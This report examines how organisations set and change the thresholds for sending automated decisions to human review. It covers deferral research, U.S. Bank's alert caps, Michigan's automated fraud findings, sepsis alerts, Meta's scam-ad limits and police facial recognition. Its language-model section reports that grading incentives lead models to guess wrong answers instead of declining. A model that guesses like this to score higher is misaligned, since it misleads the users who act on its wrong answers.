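The firm could rank each day's cases and review as many as it has time for, instead of fixing a cutoff. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) shows that, with k reviews available, the cheapest policy is to defer the k cases with the largest expected savings, leaving out any where a review would save nothing. This follows directly if deferring one case doesn't change what the firm would save on another.

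Ranking cases by expected saving can give a different order from ranking them by chance of error. Suppose a wrong decision costs £500 on one payment and £20 on another, each review costs £2, and reviewers err 2% of the time on both. The large payment has a 7% chance of error, so reviewing it saves £35 − £12 = £23 on average. The small one has a 30% chance of error, but reviewing it saves only £6 − £2.40 = £3.60. A firm that ranked by chance of error would review the small payment first.

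On an average day, ranking the £50 cases has the same effect as a 10% cutoff. On a quiet day with only 4,000 cases above 6%, reviewers using the ranking would check all of them, while under a fixed 10% cutoff they might get 2,500 and spend half the day idle. But the firm has to collect a batch of cases before it can rank them, so ranking doesn't suit decisions that have to be made in seconds.

Ranking also makes the threshold depend on attendance. If 20 of the 50 reviewers are away, the others check the top 3,000 cases and the effective cutoff rises above 10%, although nobody has changed a setting. If the 20 leave and the firm doesn't replace them, the change is permanent. The firm can detect these changes by recording the chance of error for the lowest-ranked case reviewed each day.

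### Thresholds that respond to the queue

The proof for ranking assumes that each case can be judged separately. In a busy queue, deferring one case makes later cases wait. *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, published in October 2026, accounts for this delay in deriving the best rule for a language model that can pass questions to a pool of experts through a queue of limited length. The model should defer when the expected loss from a wrong answer is greater than the cost of the expert's time plus the expected loss from the extra congestion. The loss from congestion rises with the backlog, so the model should answer more questions itself as the queue fills up.

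In the £50 example, if deferring one more case causes £1 worth of delay to the others, the cutoff rises from 6% to 8%. If it causes £2 worth, the firm has a reason to raise the cutoff to 10%, even though it pays only £2 for a review.

The paper's experiments used mathematics problems and medical exam questions. They assigned a penalty of 1 to a wrong answer, 0.25 to an expert review, and 0.03 per round to each waiting question. The experts had a 35% chance of completing a review in any round. Without a queue, the model should defer any answer that is less than 75% likely to be right. With a queue, the paper's formula lowers this threshold to at most about 69%, and it falls further as questions pile up. When the experts could answer every deferred question before the next one arrived, tracking the queue brought no benefit.

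The rule also requires an estimate of how often the model is right at each confidence level. In the experiments, a small language model answered each question 20 times, and its confidence was the share of answers that agreed. On the medical questions, one model was right only 79% of the time when all 20 answers agreed. On these questions, a version of the rule that treated confidence as the actual chance of being right had 20 to 65 times as much avoidable loss as the best version that learned from the experts' answers. The experts in these experiments never make mistakes, which makes deferral look better than it would be in practice.

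Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, studied a similar problem on online platforms. They cite Meta's figures for spring 2023 of 60 billion Facebook posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or roughly 4 million posts per reviewer. They argue that fixed thresholds waste review capacity because the numbers of posts and available reviewers both fluctuate. Their rule compares the expected harm of leaving a post to the software with the number of similar posts already waiting, and defers the post if the harm is greater. The harm depends on how long people are likely to keep viewing the post, so a short-lived post is less likely to be sent to a reviewer.

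Lykouris and Weng tested the rule in a simulation where, four fifths of the time, reviewers could handle three quarters of posts, but only one in six the rest of the time. The rule's losses stayed close to those of a benchmark that plans around the available capacity. Policies that ignored the backlog did much worse, including one that adjusted to changes in arrivals and staffing. However, they also assume that reviewers make no mistakes, and the simulation had only two types of post.

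A second simulation showed a weakness in deciding reviews by queue length. One version of the rule never sent reviewers any posts of a type that was harmful 95% of the time, because another type always took priority, so the software never learned to remove them. Lykouris and Weng solved this by reserving one place in the queue for a post whose review would improve the software's future decisions.

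A system can also weaken its own error limit when there are too few reviewers. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* proposes this for a system that lists every answer it can't rule out and decides a case only when the list contains exactly one. The lists are normally long enough to include the right answer in, say, 95% of cases. The system lowers that target until the reviewers can handle the deferred cases. The guarantee still holds, but at a lower level, such as 90%. A dashboard that showed only whether the system was meeting its current target would not show the change.

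Queue-aware thresholds make sense for a busy afternoon. During a permanent staff shortage, they settle at a looser level and eliminate the backlog, which is the most visible sign that the firm needs more reviewers. The firm could require a manager's approval before the software moves the threshold past a set limit, and accept that a queue will form when the threshold reaches that limit.

### Tired or hurried reviewers

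A firm can keep its cutoff at 6% and still get less human review, because reviewers under pressure check less carefully. *Queue & AI* (2026) models people who check AI drafts while other tasks wait. Each extra minute of checking removes the same proportion of the risk that checking can still remove, so if ten minutes halve it, twenty leave a quarter. The reviewer stops when another minute would be worth more on a different task. As the queue makes time more valuable, reviewers in the model skip the check on more drafts and spend less time on the rest. In effect, they apply their own threshold, which doesn't appear in the system's settings.

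*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) trains a system to account for how a person's accuracy may vary with the number of cases they have already handled. It sets upper and lower limits on how much work people get. During training, a penalty on deferral grows if the system defers too often, and a different penalty pushes it to defer more if it defers too rarely. An organisation worried about loosening would probably care most about the lower limit, because it stops the system from gradually taking over nearly all the cases.

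### Sharing fraud alerts among analysts

When some reviewers are better than others, each reviewer's workload matters as well as the team's total, because a deferral rule without individual limits might send every case to the best analyst. One common fix is to add a fixed penalty for each deferral, but Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, point out that a fixed penalty doesn't account for shifts and days off. Their method for fraud teams applies workload limits when it assigns cases, so the system doesn't need retraining when an analyst is ill.

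The method works in three steps:

1. A model estimates the chance that each case is fraudulent.
2. A second model estimates the chance that each analyst would decide that case correctly.
3. A solver assigns a whole batch at once, looking for the lowest expected cost of errors within each analyst's limit.

The second model needs only one analyst's decision on each past case, which is what most firms are likely to have.

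Alves and colleagues tested the method on artificial bank account applications, modelled on real ones, of which 1.1% were fraudulent. An alert model flagged suspicious applications, and the method divided them among nine simulated analysts and a classifier. In the scenario closest to the dataset's original cost assumptions, with a missed fraud counting as 1, the costs per 100 alerts were:

| Who decides the alerts | Cost of errors per 100 alerts |
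|---|---|
| Nobody (the bank rejects every flagged application) | 4.79 |
| Classifier alone | 4.58 |
| Analysts and classifier, assigned at random | 4.0 |
| Analysts and classifier, assigned by an earlier method | 3.63 |
| Analysts and classifier, assigned by the new method | 3.4 |

About half of the improvement over the classifier alone came from having people decide most of the alerts, and the other half came from matching alerts to analysts. The paper reports an average reduction of 8.4% in the cost of errors across all six scenarios, but in one of them the method did no better than random assignment. A formula generated the analysts' mistakes, so it is still unknown whether the second model could predict the mistakes of real analysts as well.

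Alves and colleagues also advise against training the classifier and the deferral rule together when staffing is unreliable. When reviewers are missing, a jointly trained classifier has to decide the cases it is worst at.

Alves and colleagues also warn that a good matching system may send the hardest cases to the best analysts, whose measured accuracy then falls. An employer might hold this against the analysts. A firm that put the measured error rates into its cutoff formula would wrongly conclude that its reviewers had got worse, and would defer fewer cases. The researchers suggest giving every analyst some randomly chosen cases, so that their results stay comparable.

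### U.S. Bank's alert caps

For years, U.S. Bank matched the amount of monitoring it did to the number of staff it had, which led to penalties. Banks in the United States must file a suspicious activity report with FinCEN, the Treasury bureau for financial crime, when they suspect that a transaction involves crime. According to FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018), the bank ran 22 queries on its transactions, each designed to find a particular suspicious pattern. From at least 2009 until July 2014, it set its software to produce a certain number of alerts each month and capped the six queries that generated the most. Investigators did not receive transactions beyond the caps.

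For much of this period the bank had 25 to 30 investigators, including 30 in 2012, when its assets were more than $340 billion. An employee wrote in notes that the number of alerts worked was increasingly "based solely on staffing levels". The bank also paid its investigators less than the market rate, and competitors hired some of them away.

A cap fixes the number of reviews and lets the threshold move. In December 2009 the bank's anti-money-laundering officer projected a 47% rise in alerts. A cap just high enough to cover every alert before such a rise would have covered only 68% afterwards. The officer told the chief compliance officer that the staff were already "stretched dangerously thin", and in April 2010 asked to discuss hiring more.

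The bank also suppressed repeat alerts. Once an account had generated an alert, the software produced no new ones for it for 90 days, however suspicious the activity and even if the first alert had led to a report. In 2013 a limited review of three queries found that this rule had suppressed about 6,888 alerts worth investigating. A review of wire transfers in June 2013 found that more than 57,000 customers had triggered alerts, possibly with some double counting, and that the bank had examined fewer than 100 of them.

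The bank had good evidence that the caps were too low. From 2007 it did below-threshold testing on alerts just outside the limits. In November 2011 its staff concluded that, over the previous year, an average of 50% of the transactions tested had led to a suspicious activity report. By not investigating such alerts, the bank was acting as though a legally required report was worth less than the work of two investigations. Some employees wanted to lower the thresholds, but in April 2012 the bank stopped the testing. FinCEN concluded that it did so because the tests showed it was failing to address an ongoing problem.

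#### What the bank hid

The bank's regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), had warned it several times against fitting its monitoring to the size of its staff. FinCEN found that the bank took steps to avoid disclosing the caps to the OCC. Compliance employees generally shared information only when the regulator asked a specific question, largely on the chief compliance officer's instructions. When new officials took over the anti-money-laundering programme in 2012, their predecessors discouraged them from removing or disclosing the caps, saying that the regulators already knew about the bank's monitoring practices and had at least tacitly approved.

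In 2013 employees drafted a presentation for the chief executive that listed the alert caps and warned that they could lead to missed reports, fines and a review of past transactions. The chief compliance officer removed the references to the caps and added favourable information about the programme. In a memo that year, the anti-money-laundering officer described the programme as an attempt to use "smoke and mirrors" on the OCC.

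The OCC had recommended an independent check of the software, which might have exposed the caps. Instead, the manager responsible for the software wrote the validation documents himself and had a colleague sign them. He told the colleague that a regulator would probably force the bank to hire outside auditors at some point, which would cost at least tens of thousands of dollars.

#### The look-back and the penalties

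The bank later reviewed transactions it had failed to examine and filed 2,121 late reports, covering more than $700 million in suspicious activity. The suppressed alerts accounted for 1,528 of those reports and over $318 million. Each review covered only six months, and FinCEN says a full review would have found many more cases.

The reviews generated more than 24,000 new alerts, so fewer than 9% led to a report, compared with half in the earlier tests. The two figures are hard to compare because the new alerts came from several different failures, but one would expect a lower yield further from the threshold. The 50% figure was a strong reason to raise the caps, but it doesn't mean that half of everything the bank had ignored was suspicious. In about 2014, an outside consultant sampled 68 accounts below the 2013 limits and found no reasonable explanation for the activity in 26 of them (38%).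 With a sample this small, the true share could be between roughly 27% and 50%.

FinCEN set a penalty of $185 million in February 2018. It agreed to treat the penalty as paid once the bank paid the Treasury $70 million and its parent company paid the $528 million it owed under an agreement with federal prosecutors. The OCC imposed another $75 million penalty. Bethencourt, in *FinCEN Fines Former Compliance Executive for AML Failures*, puts the fines and forfeitures at more than $613 million.

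If an investigator cost $100,000 a year, doubling the team of 30 would have cost $3 million a year. The penalties would have paid for the extra staff for about 200 years. But a manager deciding in 2010 would have weighed a guaranteed saving every year against an unknown chance of getting caught.

In March 2020, FinCEN imposed a $450,000 penalty on Michael LaFontaine, the bank's former chief operational risk officer, for failing to prevent violations during his tenure. Banking Dive quotes FinCEN's director as saying that regulators and LaFontaine's subordinates had warned him about the caps. The law firm Paul, Weiss, in *FinCEN Imposes Its First Penalty on a Bank Compliance Officer* (2020), described the case as the first of its kind.

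Enforcement records like these are the best evidence of motive here because investigators can obtain memos and draft presentations that outsiders would never see. FinCEN's finding that the bank acted "willfully" is weaker evidence of motive than it might seem, since in this area of law the word includes reckless disregard. The memos show that people inside the bank knew about the risk, and FinCEN found that the bank kept the caps because they allowed it to employ fewer people.

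The records can't show how common the practice is. U.S. Bank was probably not alone, because FinCEN had already told the industry that it considered capping alerts based on staffing reckless, and the draft presentation described action against other banks for similar problems. But a bank that caps its alerts and is never investigated leaves no public record, and nobody has published a count.

### Michigan's unemployment fraud system

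Michigan went further and used software to accuse people of fraud without human review. The state's unemployment agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in 2013. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, MiDAS searched claimants' records for discrepancies, automatically determined whether they had committed fraud, and collected money by intercepting tax refunds and garnishing wages. In the terms of the £50 example, coverage of these cases was 100%, and no case went to a reviewer, however high the chance of error.

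The process was fully automatic, according to a court ruling in Justia's *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2020). The software flagged a case, generated a questionnaire and issued a determination, using fixed logic instead of a confidence score. According to the summary of the later appeal in Justia's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), claimants who failed to return the questionnaire or chose certain multiple-choice answers received a finding of fraud. The software could therefore treat a claimant who had moved house and never received the questionnaire the same way as one who was hiding something.

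The agency also wanted to automate as much of the claims process as possible, so the shortage of reviewers doesn't seem to have been its only motive. Another ruling in the case, also published by Justia, quotes a contractor's recommendation to change a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud because they considered such a finding too punitive. That reluctance may have been claimants' main protection against weak evidence.

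Mistakes were expensive for the people accused. Government Technology reported that Michigan charged quadruple penalties, the highest in the country, and that many people faced bills of tens of thousands of dollars.

The error rate depends on which cases one counts. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that the system had flagged 53,633 cases of fraud, and that a state review of some of them found that 93% were wrong. Courthouse News put the number of people wrongly accused at 20,000 or more. That would be at least 37% of the flagged cases, so the 93% shouldn't be applied to all flagged cases.

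Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that, according to the state auditor, only 8% of fraud findings survived an appeal. This is a poor estimate for people who didn't appeal, because those with a good case are more likely to appeal. But the auditor also found that the agency had failed to give proper notice in 2014, so some wrongly accused people could not appeal in time.

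The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment insurance agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives a lower figure. By May 2017 the agency had reviewed 14,454 of a group of 28,000 cases and overturned 6,872 of them, or 47.5%. In 72% of these reversals, it had averaged a person's wages over a whole quarter. Someone who earned $6,000 in the first six weeks of a 13-week quarter and then lost their job would appear to have earned about $460 every week, including the weeks when they claimed benefits. The agency reversed such findings unless the employer supplied weekly figures, and employers often didn't, so some of the reversals may reflect missing evidence rather than proven innocence.

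The agency stopped deciding fraud cases automatically in August 2015 and returned them to trained staff. By then, much of the checking had moved to the courts that hear appeals. FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016) reports that the appeals backlog peaked at more than 26,000 cases in April 2015. Some of those appeals may not have involved fraud, but each needed a judge's time, and claimants who wanted a person to look at the evidence had to wait in that queue.

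## Deciding who may set and change it

An organisation saves money by sending fewer cases to reviewers, but the resulting errors often harm its customers, its patients or strangers. Who controls the threshold therefore affects the level it ends up at. Giving control to someone with a compliance title offers little protection on its own, since U.S. Bank's chief compliance officer helped to hide the alert caps.

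### A vendor's default and a hospital's choice

Sepsis is an extreme response to infection that can damage organs and kill, and early treatment improves a patient's chances. Epic Systems, which sells patient-record software, supplies American hospitals with a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. If the score reaches the hospital's threshold, an alert prompts a clinician to consider treatment. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version of the model by August 2025. More than 100 organisations still used the first.

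Epic and the hospitals that use its sepsis model share control of the threshold. Epic recommended a score of 25 for a first evaluation of the model's second version, and each health system then picks its own threshold after testing the model locally (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*). A health system can also have the model adjusted to its own past patients, which may change what a score of 25 means there.

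Tuttle and colleagues tested the recommended score on 31,951 hospital visits at three hospitals in the Boston area. They used the unadjusted model, and the clinical teams did not see its scores. At a threshold of 25, it flagged 62% of the patients who developed sepsis, with six false alerts for every true one. Over the 11-week study, that averaged about 58 flagged patients a day, eight of whom were developing sepsis.

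Those figures use only each patient's highest score, but clinicians may see repeated alerts during a stay. When the researchers evaluated the scores hour by hour, they found 24 false alerts for every true one, a level they think hospitals probably could not sustain.

The same threshold also performed very differently across age groups. Among patients under 34, it caught 35% of sepsis cases and wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of the other patients. Among those over 69, it caught 67% and wrongly flagged 32%. A threshold of 25 would therefore produce far more false alerts at a hospital with mostly elderly patients than at one with younger patients.

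Wong and colleagues studied 227,091 hospital visits at four large health systems, all of which had adjusted the model to their own patients. For each system, they found the threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases and counted the alerts it would produce. They did not test a score of 25.

| Health system | Score that catches 60% of cases | Share of flagged patients who developed sepsis | Alerts per case caught within 12 hours |
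|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 14 | 13% | 35 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 29 | 26% | 26 |
| Emory Healthcare | 37 | 25% | 22 |
| MetroHealth | 35 | 20% | 21 |

At a threshold of 25, Michigan would have missed more than 40% of its cases, while Emory would have caught more than 60% and dealt with more alerts. Wong and colleagues call the alert burden high, since staff would have to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case that develops within 12 hours. The number falls to four to eight if the aim is only to identify patients who will develop sepsis during their stay. That rate might be good enough for a watchlist, though not for calling a doctor to the bedside.

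A hospital can reduce the burden without changing the threshold by silencing repeat alerts for eight hours. In Wong and colleagues' simulation, this greatly reduced the number of alerts, but most of the remaining ones were still false. More worryingly, Tuttle and colleagues found that an early false alert can silence a later one that would have come just before the patient became septic. With silencing, the model's ability to tell patients at risk from the others fell almost to chance. U.S. Bank's 90-day rule on repeat alerts had the same weakness.

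A higher threshold means fewer interruptions for nurses and doctors, but it puts patients at risk when the system misses their sepsis, although a clinician may still notice it without an alert. The hospital has to answer for both the interruptions and the missed cases, which is a good reason to let it choose the threshold. Epic doesn't have to staff the response to its alerts or treat the patients the system misses.

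But local choice only helps if hospitals do the local testing, and Wong and colleagues say that health systems commonly adopt sepsis tools without it. Also, no choice of threshold can help patients who meet the criteria for sepsis before the scores are reliable. Epic advises against relying on scores from a patient's first hour until a blood count is available, and at Michigan, 30% of patients with sepsis met the criteria during that period.

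### Meta's limits on banning advertisers

In November 2025, Jeff Horwitz of Reuters reported that, according to internal documents, Meta banned an advertiser only when its automated systems predicted fraud with at least 95% certainty. If the certainty was lower but the systems still flagged the advertiser as a likely scammer, Meta charged it more for ads. The threshold therefore determined which of two automatic responses a suspected scammer received.

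Suppose a company's only options were to ban an advertiser or do nothing. With a 95% cutoff, it would be treating a ban on one honest advertiser as just as bad as leaving 19 fraudsters alone. An honest advertiser may stay for years and even a scammer pays for ads, so this could make sense for a company that counts only its own losses and not the savings that the fraudsters' victims lose.

The higher prices, which Meta calls "penalty bids", make it harder for suspected scammers to win ad auctions. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, told Reuters that tests showed fewer reports of scams and slightly lower advertising revenue. So the policy probably protected some users. But when a suspected scammer still won an auction, Meta earned more from the ad than it would have without the penalty.

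According to the documents, in the first half of 2025 the team that vetted suspicious advertisers was not allowed to take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its total revenue, or about $135 million out of $90 billion. Another document put Meta's income from scam ads with a higher legal risk at $3.5 billion every six months. If both figures are right, the team could have removed about 4% of those ads, measured by revenue, before reaching its limit.

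Like U.S. Bank's alert caps, such a limit on lost revenue stays the same even if the number of scams doubles. The limit also covered honest ads that Meta blocked by mistake, so each mistake left less room for removing real scams, and the team had a reason to act only when it was nearly certain. Blocking a big spender used up more of the limit than blocking a small one. According to other documents, a small advertiser had to be flagged for financial fraud at least eight times before Meta blocked it, while some large accounts could collect more than 500 strikes.

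Stone said the 0.15% came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. He also said the documents gave "a selective view" of Meta's work against fraud, and that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% in 18 months. However, the manager in charge of the effort had written to colleagues, "We have specific revenue guardrails." The team may well have treated the figure as a limit even if Meta's finance staff regarded it as a forecast.

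#### When human review protects the advertiser

A second Reuters investigation, by Horwitz and Engen Tham, found that human review could help suspected scammers. Meta sells most of its advertising in China through 11 large agencies. When its software flagged an ordinary advertiser's ad, Meta often took it down at once. If the ad came through one of these agencies, Meta kept showing it until a person had checked it, which could take days or never happen. According to one document, the delay gave scammers enough time to "accomplish their objectives".

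In May 2025, Meta's staff found 800 accounts that had run $28 million in prohibited ads in a month. More than 75% of the money came from accounts with this protection. When one employee asked whether Meta would punish the agencies, another said no, because "the revenue impact is too high". The enforcement team proposed closing accounts responsible for $2.8 million a month, but first wanted to check that the colleagues in charge of advertising growth would not object. If this was normal practice, the people who stood to lose revenue had something close to a veto. Stone said the numbers were not final and that Meta had removed many dozens of accounts.

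#### Developments in 2026

Meta (2026) announced in March that it had removed more than 159 million scam ads the previous year, 92% of them before anyone reported them. This figure is hard to compare with Meta's internal estimate of 15 billion high-risk scam ads a day, because the estimate counts every time a user sees an ad. Meta also said that advertisers with verified identities would bring in 90% of its advertising revenue by the end of 2026, up from 70%. According to The Record, Meta said it was not aiming for 100% because verification works best as part of a "multi-layered, risk-based approach". Verification may well reduce fraud, but Meta did not mention the 95% threshold or the revenue limit in its announcement.

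Several lawsuits followed the Reuters articles. Santa Clara County's *Complaint for Violations of the False Advertising Law* (2026) alleges that Meta used the revenue limit to protect the profits it made from scams. The complaint relies heavily on Reuters, so it does not independently confirm the documents. According to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Sued by California County Over ‘Scam’ Advertisements* (2026), the county wants a court order against Meta, civil penalties and repayment of victims' losses.

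Meta won a different case in June, when a federal judge dismissed a suit over investment scams on Facebook. Federal securities law barred the investors' claims, according to Law360's *Meta Beats Investors' Suit Over AI-Powered Facebook Scams*, so the ruling provides little evidence of whether Meta's enforcement was adequate. MediaPost's *Meta Pushes Court To Toss Scam Ads Suit* (2026) quotes another court filing, in which Meta argued that its terms of service do not promise "the impossible task" of keeping all misleading content from users. That is a fair point, but a company that can't catch every scam still has to decide how certain it must be before it acts.

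### A police threshold that lasted a month

British police forces can search more than 19 million custody photographs for faces that resemble a suspect's. The software returns possible matches that score above a threshold, and trained staff have to check them before anyone acts on them.

In September 2024, police chiefs learned that the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, had found the software more likely to suggest a wrong match for women, Black people and people aged 40 or under. The National Police Chiefs' Council raised the threshold, which greatly reduced this bias, but reversed the change a month later after forces complained of fewer leads. According to Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, the higher threshold had cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56% to 14%.

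In 1,000 searches, 420 fewer would have produced a lead. The figures don't separate real suspects from innocent people who look like them, so they can't show how much useful information the police lost. Later test results give a hint. Tom Quinn, writing for the technology site Digit, reports false positive rates of 5.5% for Black people, 4.0% for Asian people and 0.04% for white people. A false positive rate usually means how often a search for someone who is not in the database still returns a match. On that definition, 1,000 such searches would produce about 55 false matches for Black people and fewer than one for white people.

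If these rates held at the forces' usual threshold, false matches would account for only a small part of the 420, and the forces would have lost many useful leads. But everyday searches may use worse photographs than the tests did. The Home Office (the ministry in charge of policing) and the chiefs' council also refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold the police used.

The higher threshold was in one sense looser, because more searches ended without a trained person looking at a face. But it was safer for innocent people in the database, because human review here starts with a police officer treating them as possible suspects. A lower threshold benefits the police, and perhaps victims of crime, but harms the people it wrongly picks out, who are disproportionately Black, Asian or female.

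#### The official response

DESIblitz reports that Amanda Blakeman, the chief constable who leads on the database for the council, said the decision to return to the original threshold "was not taken lightly" and was meant to protect the public. The Home Office said police had reissued training and guidance to keep the bias from influencing investigations, and had updated their equality assessments. It also asked the police inspectorate to investigate.

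The Home Office minister Sarah Jones (2026) said in *Police*, a written answer to Parliament in March 2026, that one chief constable sets the threshold for all forces on behalf of the council. The Home Office issues no guidance on it. She also said that tests of a replacement algorithm showed it "can be used at settings with no statistically significant bias". The bias could still return, because someone has to choose such a setting and keep it when forces ask for more leads.

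People outside the police had little opportunity to object in 2024. According to an earlier answer from Jones, the Home Office received the first findings in March 2024 and ministers learned of the bias in October, the month of the reversal. The data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, found out more than a year later. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), its deputy commissioner said it was "disappointing" not to have heard earlier, despite regular contact with the Home Office and police.

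The official defence relies on people catching the software's mistakes, but inspectors found in November 2026 that this doesn't always happen. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), a summary of the Guardian's coverage of the inspection, reports that some investigators did not know that a match is only a lead that needs further enquiries. Some acted on possible matches without enough checking, and in a few cases officers relied on them too heavily. Wilding and Boffey report that, by November 2025, forces had recorded no wrongful arrests from these searches. Nobody knows how many people the police have questioned because of a false match.

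The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) says the government will create an independent watchdog for police technology. The watchdog could help here if the police had to tell it about known bias and justify any threshold change to it in advance.

### When a language model should decline to answer

The companies that develop language models largely determine when a model answers a question and when it says it doesn't know. A company may never write down a threshold, because the model learns this behaviour during training. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that the usual way of grading models encourages guessing. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model with even a 10% chance of being right scores higher on average by guessing.

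They propose putting a confidence target, t, in the instructions for each question. The model should answer only if it is more than t confident. It gets one point for a right answer, nothing for declining and a penalty of t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. The penalty is 1 point for a target of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%. If the model has probability p of being right, its average score for answering is

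p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. This is Chow's rule again, with the cost of declining set to 1 − t when an error costs 1.

Suppose a test has 100 questions. A model has a 95% chance of being right on 60 of them, a 60% chance on 25 and a 20% chance on the other 15. The table compares answering every question with answering only those where the model's chance of being right is above a 75% target.

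| Policy | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score without a penalty | Score with a 3-point penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 75 | 25 | 0 | 75 | 0 |
| Answer only above 75% | 57 | 3 | 40 | 57 | 48 |

A developer whose reputation depends on the ordinary score has good reason to train the first behaviour, which scores higher, although many users would prefer the second. Users bear the consequences when they act on one of the 25 wrong answers.

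A stated target would make the threshold visible and let someone other than the developer choose it. A hospital could ask for a 95% chance of a correct answer on questions about drug interactions, while someone looking for ideas might accept 30%. But the target only works if the model can judge that chance well. An overconfident model, like the one that answered medical questions in the queueing experiments, would answer too often and miss the target.

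Leading models still differ widely in how often they guess. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. The firm takes the questions a model fails to answer correctly and calculates the share it answered wrongly instead of declining. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had a rate of 59% in the firm's November 2026 report *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...*. In late October, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* reported rates of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

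In the example above, the rate would be 100% for the model that answers everything and 7% for the other. A high guessing rate doesn't always mean many errors, though. A model that gets 90 of 100 questions right and guesses wrong on the rest has a rate of 100% but makes 10 errors, while a model that gets 40 right and has a rate of 50% makes 30. Still, a range from 4% to 59% suggests that developers have trained in, or at least accepted, very different thresholds, and most users can't tell which one they are getting.

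Developers also decide which conversations their staff should see and which should go to the police. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) described a system that sends conversations to a small team of reviewers when a user appears to be planning to harm others. The reviewers could refer a case to the police if they found an imminent threat of serious physical harm. OpenAI changed its referral criteria in 2026. Accepting weaker evidence means that the company will report more real threats, but also that the police will visit more people who were only angry or writing fiction. The company sets the criteria, although potential victims and wrongly reported users would bear most of the harm.

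### Local or central control

The sepsis results are a strong argument for local control. The score that catches 60% of cases ranged from 14 to 37 across four health systems, so a single national threshold would have suited few of them. Local staff know how many nurses are on duty and what happens after an alert. They can also react quickly if their mix of patients changes, as it did during COVID-19.

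But they may not have enough data to choose well. If a small hospital tests a threshold on 50 sepsis cases and catches 30, it would estimate that the threshold catches 60% of cases, but the true figure could easily be anywhere from about 46% to 72%. A central team can combine data from many hospitals and find out whether a threshold works badly for a particular group. It can also apply the same standard in different places. Consistency matters more for police searches than for sepsis alerts, because it's hard to justify treating someone as a suspect in one county on evidence that would be too weak in the next.

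Central control should also separate the threshold from daily workload, but this helps little if the person in charge depends on the people who want the change or has to meet the same budget. A ward manager with too few nurses has an obvious reason to raise an alert threshold, while someone at head office doesn't have to get through that night's alerts. The police threshold was already under central control, yet it lasted only a month once the forces complained. Meta's central control did not keep revenue concerns from affecting enforcement either.

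None of these cases compares the same system under both arrangements, so they can't show which produces fewer errors, but they do suggest dividing the decision. A central body could set the highest acceptable error rate, including for particular groups, and local staff could choose any threshold that stays within it. Managers who would save money or get more leads could propose a change, and someone accountable for the errors would approve or reject it. That person would also need a say in staffing, because rejecting a looser threshold might otherwise leave the existing reviewers with more cases than they can properly check.

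An organisation might also let local staff tighten a threshold immediately but require approval to loosen it. This would work reasonably well for bank alerts, where a lower threshold mainly adds work for staff. It would fail for the police searches, where a lower threshold produces more matches to check and puts more innocent people under suspicion. Before writing such a rule, the organisation has to decide which errors the rule should prevent.

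## Recording the threshold and controlling changes

A customer who disputes a decision a year later may want to know why no person reviewed the case. To find out, an outsider needs the case's score, the version of the model that produced it and the threshold in force at the time, which the firm may have changed since. To judge whether that threshold was reasonable, the outsider also needs to know how the firm chose it and what results the firm expected.

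### What a threshold record should contain

A record should begin with the value and its meaning, because "10%" could be a chance of error or a chance of fraud, and the system could defer the cases above or below it. It should also name the population, because the same cutoff can give very different results in different groups. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) reports that Epic's end-of-life model, at a cutoff of 45, flagged 63% of the deaths within a year among patients with metastatic cancer, but only 23% among people aged 65 or over in general.

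The record needs to include the versions of the model and any equipment that feeds it data. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues, 2026) describes a British screening programme where the vendor's threshold produced a recall rate of 48.3%. Local calibration cut the rate to 13.0%, but it roughly tripled after a software upgrade on the mammography machines. The programme needed a separate threshold for each version of that software.

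A firm's record should also describe the data and the method behind the threshold, including whether the team measured the error rate on the same cases it used to choose it. The dental guideline *PRIDASE 2024 guidelines for reporting diagnostic accuracy studies in endodontics* similarly asks researchers to say whether they fixed a cutoff before the study or picked it after seeing the results. If they picked the best-looking cutoff afterwards, the reported accuracy will probably be too high.

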